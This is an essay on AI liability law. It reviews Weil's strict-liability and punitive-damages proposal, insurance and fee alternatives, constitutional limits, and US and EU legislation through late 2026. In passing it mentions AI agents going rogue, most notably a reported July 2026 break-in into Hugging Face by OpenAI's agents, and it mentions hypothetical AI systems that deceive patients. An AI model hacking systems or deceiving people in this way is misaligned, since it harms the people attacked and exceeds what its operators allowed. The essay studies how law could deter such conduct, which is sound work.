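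The LessWrong commenter who thought bankruptcy would deter companies enough was considering a harm on the scale of the September 11 attacks, which could create enough liability to bankrupt Meta or Google. But a company that would go bankrupt over a harm of that size has nothing more to lose from a larger one.

Joint and several liability, which another commenter suggested, helps mainly when one of the responsible companies is insolvent. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. In most US states, the company that pays the award can seek contributions from the others. But even if each company had $10 billion and the plaintiff could collect all of it, the total would be $30 billion, three times what one company could pay. This is consistent with Weil's estimate of a less than tenfold increase.

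A later proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) goes further by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what any one of them can pay, even if they did not cause the harm. It is modeled on the state associations through which US insurers cover a failed insurer's obligations. Rival companies would then have a reason to monitor one another, as business partners already do under ordinary joint liability. The companies' combined funds would still be finite. The proposal cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus.

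Another objection was that a company able to kill millions of people with its AI would be a geopolitical superpower, and might stop caring about national laws. This is less of a problem for Weil's scheme than for ordinary liability, because his lawsuits would follow a small accident, when the company is presumably still subject to the courts. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules early so that companies know what they will owe before the first case, but this won't deter a company that expects to be beyond the reach of the courts by the time of the judgment.

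Weil did acknowledge some related problems. Liability works less well if governments nationalise AI, and victims of a company that operates abroad may need a treaty under which countries enforce one another's tort judgments. He thought such a treaty might not be feasible, particularly between the United States and China.

### Compulsory insurance

Damages deter only people who think they may have to pay them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that judge their models safest, however irrationally. Weil gave Filan the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe AI posed an extinction risk.

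Weil intends compulsory insurance to deal with this problem. Before training, the required coverage would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and before deployment, on those found in testing. A developer could go ahead only if it could get an affordable policy or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than developers because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. The premium would also give the developer an immediate cost to consider, rather than a possible judgment years later.

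Insurance is a good remedy when a developer underrates the risk. Weil hoped it would also help with a lack of warning shots, but it is poorly suited to that. An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and nobody would be left to file claims after an extinction. If the insurer also thinks a warning shot is very unlikely, it can offer a cheap policy for a very dangerous system. Weil accepted in August 2024 that his scheme fails if developers *and their insurers* are confident that the relevant cases will not arise.

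One commenter on the 2024 EA Forum post against strict liability expected insurers to cap their policies in the millions of dollars, so that developers would go on ignoring any risk large enough to bankrupt them. Another thought that the biggest companies, which pose most of the catastrophic risk, would insure themselves. That commenter also doubted that insurers could judge how companies train AI. An insurer can tell a hospital not to rely on an AI reading of a CT scan without a human check, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell a laboratory which training technique to avoid.

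Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, addresses most of these doubts. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm overall, given that covering part of a company's losses also makes the company less careful. Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would require many companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Under such a mandate, insurers would compete for customers and wait for data on losses before putting much effort into pricing. The largest companies would self-insure through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

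Trout would instead require a few major developers to buy much larger policies for catastrophic risks, and would not let them use captive insurers. He hopes this would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers owned jointly. A precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results. An AI insurer with similar expertise might be able to judge a training technique after all.

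Trout is less hopeful about the size of the policies. He puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion, twice the figure Weil gave Filan. But a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so insurance would add little for them. In 2025 he thought such a judgment might bankrupt many of the start-ups, though perhaps not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. He therefore concluded, to his surprise, that insurance would do more about overconfidence, the race for market share and underinvestment in safety research than about companies' inability to pay.

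Price is another obstacle. Trout expects that any insurers willing to provide cover will exclude many risks or demand premiums above 10% of the policy limit, which would be more than $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. He finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well once they know what kind of event to consider, as with nuclear accidents. They did poorly at pricing terrorism before 2001 and business closures during the pandemic because they had not foreseen those losses. An AI catastrophe could easily resemble the losses they failed to foresee, although so many people have warned of one that insurers can hardly overlook it.

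The commenter who expected low caps preferred to let people sue to stop a harm before it happened. A practising lawyer in the same thread agreed that regulation or court orders were the realistic ways to control risks that would bankrupt a company, but saw serious problems with court orders. Courts would have to act quickly and would often be wrong, and there is usually no practical way to compensate a company that a court has wrongly stopped. Plaintiffs all over the country could bring the same case, and would need to convince only one of several hundred federal judges. Foreign courts might block American companies for strategic reasons. The lawyer thought sending all such cases to a single court would solve the problem of too many judges but not the problem of foreign courts. California's suit avoids some of this because a public official is bringing it after an incident.

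### Charging before anything goes wrong

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, made four objections to Weil's proposal for punitive damages. The damages would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Accidents that correlate with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlations inconsistently and without using all the available information. The resulting signal would be so noisy that companies might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

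Trout proposed that the government insure developers against the catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, and charge them for it in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

Developers would like to report low probabilities, so Trout would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Someone who expects most other people to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, so that lying would mainly reduce competitors' fees. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government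 would contribute more to projects that more developers supported.

The scheme has advantages over punitive damages. Developers pay before they train, so it doesn't depend on a warning shot or on a solvent defendant after an accident. It also gives developers no reason to hide warning shots from the courts, although it might give them a reason to hide evidence from the experts.

The main weakness is that everything depends on the survey, and the payments may make experts honest but can't make them well informed. Trout admits that the government could not pay out after an extinction either, so for that risk the fee is in effect a tax. Weil had already told Filan that he did not want to tax AI risk, because if officials could tell how dangerous a system was before its release, they could decide whether to allow it. He also wanted any charge to fall on misalignment and not on AI in general.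 Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is at a given level of it. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for models trained with the same amount of computing power. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants. Those fees were based on a plant's maximum output, so the only precaution they rewarded was building a smaller plant.

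## Whether courts or legislatures would adopt the proposal

Weil proposes two changes to the law, the second much harder to get than the first. Judges could make AI developers strictly liable by extending a doctrine that already covers explosives and wild animals. Making a company pay for a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be a bigger break with existing law, although Weil thinks either courts or legislatures could do it.

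### Is AI training abnormally dangerous?

In Noema, Weil argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems nobody understands like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Someone who does either must pay for injuries to passers-by, however careful they were.

His law review draft uses the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often consult but need not follow. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

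- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
- it is not an activity of common usage.

Weil considers the condition about common usage easy to meet, because only a few companies have the computing power to train and deploy a frontier model. He expects a dispute over the risk. He thinks the evidence shows that reasonable care may not be enough, but he says that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

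Even a sympathetic court might apply the test to only some of the harms Weil has in mind. The test covers physical harm, which the patients in his drug trial example suffered, but the victims of an internet scam lose only money. It also covers only risks that remain when everyone takes reasonable care. A criminal who misuses a model isn't taking reasonable care, so the test seems to fit misalignment better than misuse.

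Within three months of Weil's first post, Cecil Abungu and co-authors argued on the EA Forum that the AI safety community should give up on strict liability. They thought the comparison between AI and blasting was weak. When judges made the owners of dynamite and wild animals strictly liable, people had already seen what these could do, and experts and the public agreed about the danger. AI had not yet caused a global catastrophe, and experts disagreed about whether it would. They also argued that AI has large benefits for people other than the developer and that it acts autonomously, unlike trains or chemicals. One commenter replied that autonomy strengthens the case for strict liability, since nobody can make the AI system itself pay.

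This is a reasonable prediction of how a cautious judge would think, but a poor guide to what the law should be. A rule that applies only after the danger is obvious can't help with a disaster that nobody survives.

Abungu and co-authors also wrote that "even Gabriel Weil accepts" that AI training was "super unlikely" to meet the legal definition. Weil objected in the comments and quoted his draft at length. In it, he wrote that courts persuaded of the extinction risk should treat training and deployment as abnormally dangerous, and that this would be consistent with the reasons for having the category. But he also wrote that strict liability is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine". The two sides therefore mostly agree about what a court would do if it just followed precedent, but disagree about whether it should go further.

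### Fairness and the cost of suing

In the same post, Abungu and co-authors call strict liability unfair because developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, yet would have to pay regardless of what they did to make it safe. They compare this with indirect discrimination, where a practice has an unintended discriminatory effect. In most countries, a defendant can try to justify the practice before the court decides on liability.

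A commenter answered that every rule is unfair to someone. After an accident, the loss has to fall on the developer, the victim, the victim's insurer or the taxpayer. Anyone who objects to strict liability as unfair must think it worse to burden a careful developer than an injured bystander. Abungu accepted that some unfairness was unavoidable but said a court should at least consider the circumstances first. I find the commenter more convincing, because the developer, unlike the bystander, chose to run the risk and expected to profit from it.

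Abungu and co-authors would keep liability based on fault but make the developer prove it was not at fault. They note that the law treats airlines this way after an accident. They concede that research has found strict liability can lead companies to make safer products, but they think sufficiently demanding duties of care would do the same. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, partly because it is flexible enough to cover the very different things a general-purpose model can do.

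The best reply came from a practising lawyer, who concluded that for small and medium harms, the realistic choice is between strict liability and not holding AI companies liable. Suppose an AI system causes you to break your leg, and you lose between $50,000 and $100,000 in medical bills and wages. Even if the developer has the burden of proof, you need lawyers and experts who can answer its evidence about a complex system, and they could easily cost more than you would win. Plane crashes are different because they usually kill or badly injure several people, so enough money is at stake to cover the legal costs.

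Weil's scheme depends on victims of fairly small accidents going to court. Strict liability removes the dispute over fault, but his punitive damages would still require expensive experts to argue about the size of the uninsurable risk. The awards could easily pay for them, though. In one of his examples, a patient with $100,000 of harm receives another $20 million, and many lawyers would take that case for a share of the award.

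The lawyer also suggested class actions for small claims. If 10,000 people each lose $1,000 in similar circumstances, they could share the cost of proving fault, unless their contracts force each of them into separate arbitration. Letting them sue together despite those contracts would also require a change in the law.

Commenters also raised problems with evidence. A British commenter on Weil's post said that algorithms have little intellectual property protection in England and Wales once they are public, so companies are very reluctant to disclose them in court, even when they are in the right. A commenter on LessWrong expected elderly judges to rely on hired AI experts to say what was foreseeable, which would leave the outcome open to favouritism and ignorance.

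Strict liability could also make evidence scarcer. One commenter on the Abungu post worried that laboratories would be less willing to reveal dangerous capabilities or incidents voluntarily. Abungu thought this was already happening with reports of cybersecurity incidents. But negligence liability also gives companies a reason for secrecy, perhaps a stronger one, because internal safety records are often the best evidence of fault. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead reward openness. PYMNTS reports that developers could claim immunity when licensed professionals use their products, but only if the developers publish a model card (a description of the model) and key design specifications.

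### The limits on punitive damages

The punitive damages face more serious legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and a developer that took reasonable care has shown neither. In an August 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argued that this requirement conflicts with one of the main reasons for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little. He noted that law and economics scholars have long made this complaint. Judges develop most tort law, so they could drop the requirement without legislation.

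Courts have much less freedom over the size of the award. The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy this. The patient in Weil's example would get 200 times the compensatory damages. If courts allowed only nine times, each of the 100 patients would receive $900,000, and the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion the scheme requires for the uninsurable risk.

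Weil says that some precedents support punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on compensatory damages of $19,000, more than 500 times as much. Several justices considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. This supports Weil's view that courts should consider harm that didn't happen, but the defendant in that case was trying to cheat someone, while a developer whose system deceives patients may have been trying to prevent the deception.

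*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger problem for Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill would be in that position. Weil could answer that he wants to deter a risk rather than punish an injury, but no court has accepted that argument for a risk of this kind.

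A state legislature can abolish the malice requirement for punitive damages, but it can't override the constitutional limits on them. It could make the awards more likely to survive review by publishing a formula, since the Supreme Court is partly concerned that defendants have fair notice of how much they might owe. It could also collect the money as a fee or a civil penalty, though the scheme would then look more like Trout's than like a lawsuit.

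The better argument for a statute is that a legislature can pass it before an accident happens. A court can announce a new rule only after an accident, a lawsuit and usually an appeal, and until then developers have to guess what the rule will be. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore asked legislatures to create a clear expectation of liability in advance. If AI advances quickly, the first judgment could come after companies have built the systems it should have influenced.

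### Other legal systems

These details are specific to the United States. Countries with civil-law systems, such as Germany, generally don't award punitive damages. Strict liability would be easier for them to adopt, because many already apply it to some dangerous activities. The British commenter thought that tort law could still work in the UK, where punitive damages are rare, but would have to rely more on data protection and human rights law.

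Abungu and co-authors expected competition with China to discourage the adoption of strict liability. A commenter replied that the law of the place where the harm occurs would probably apply, so a Chinese company with American customers would face the same rules as an American one. Abungu also said that governments want AI companies to have offices in their countries and fear that tough liability rules will drive them away. But a company would gain little by moving its office if liability depends on where the harm occurs.

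### The political forecast

Abungu and co-authors wanted safety advocates to focus on proposals with more than a 40% chance of success. They put strict liability's chance below 15%, citing economic and military competition and the lack of agreement about the risk. They acknowledged that the odds might change if AI caused some harmful events.

Several commenters thought this was too pessimistic, or at least too confident. One, who had previously underestimated how far politicians would go, expected opinion to change quickly. Another pointed out that some people who consider the risk low, such as Robin Hanson, also favour strict liability. The lawyer agreed that courts would not adopt it by extending existing doctrine but thought legislatures might, once voters realised that the alternative was often no compensation. The United States already compensates workplace and vaccine injuries without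 proof of fault.

Events have partly supported each side. Abungu and co-authors cited the European Union's draft AI Liability Directive as evidence, because it kept liability based on fault and only made fault easier to prove. The directive would have set aside strict liability in favor of something close to the alternative they recommended, but the European Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

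The EU has gone further with product liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a directive that treats AI and other software as products and imposes strict liability when they are defective, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. Abungu and co-authors argued, however, that proving a product defective is much the same as proving fault, and that judges would probably turn any strict liability for AI into something similar to fault-based liability.

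Several US proposals have the same ambiguity. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. Bexis (2025) explains that it would allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. The draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability.

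Weil has had more success in the states, at least in getting bills introduced. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), he strongly supported a Rhode Island bill that would help victims when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. The bill would move the question of fault from the developer to the system, so a patient deceived by an AI would not have to show that the developer trained it carelessly. A New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using them, but it was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

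California did pass a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Humanoid Liability notes that it does not create strict liability. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* reports that Michigan legislators have considered letting children and their guardians seek punitive damages for what a chatbot did to a child. Those damages have no evident connection with uninsurable risk.

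The closest match to Weil's argument about dangerous activities is a model state bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* describes frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous and would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill's summary lists no punitive damages.

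This threshold excludes most of the accidents Weil wants to use. The harm in his drug trial example would fall far below it, so the patients would still have to rely on existing law. For a company that can pay at most $10 billion, the bill would mainly affect harms between about $1 billion and $10 billion.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The harmful events that Abungu and co-authors had allowed for came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that by October the Trump administration was promoting liability as a way to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

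The Trump administration also favors using liability law, but not in the way Weil proposes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Weil starts from the claim that existing law is too weak. Now at the University of Houston, he warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent.

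Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to amend that statute. Their bill would make AI companies civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they were knowingly reckless, and developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

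This is liability for fault, much as Abungu and co-authors recommended, but without the reversed burden of proof. It would not help in the case that worries Weil most, where a developer uses every standard safeguard and they still fail. Even so, Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

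Representative Lori Trahan, a leading House Democrat, went further with the draft CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is the strict liability Weil wants.

The estimate of under 15% had no deadline, so it is too early to score it. Strict liability has become a more serious political proposal than Abungu and co-authors expected, but the US measures that contain it are still drafts or bills. Weil's proposal for punitive damages has made much less progress. None of these measures is reported to make a developer pay for the catastrophe it risked.

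Weil (2026) continued his campaign in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published by Just Security on 30 October. He called for three changes to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in liability in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, especially for the companies that develop the models.
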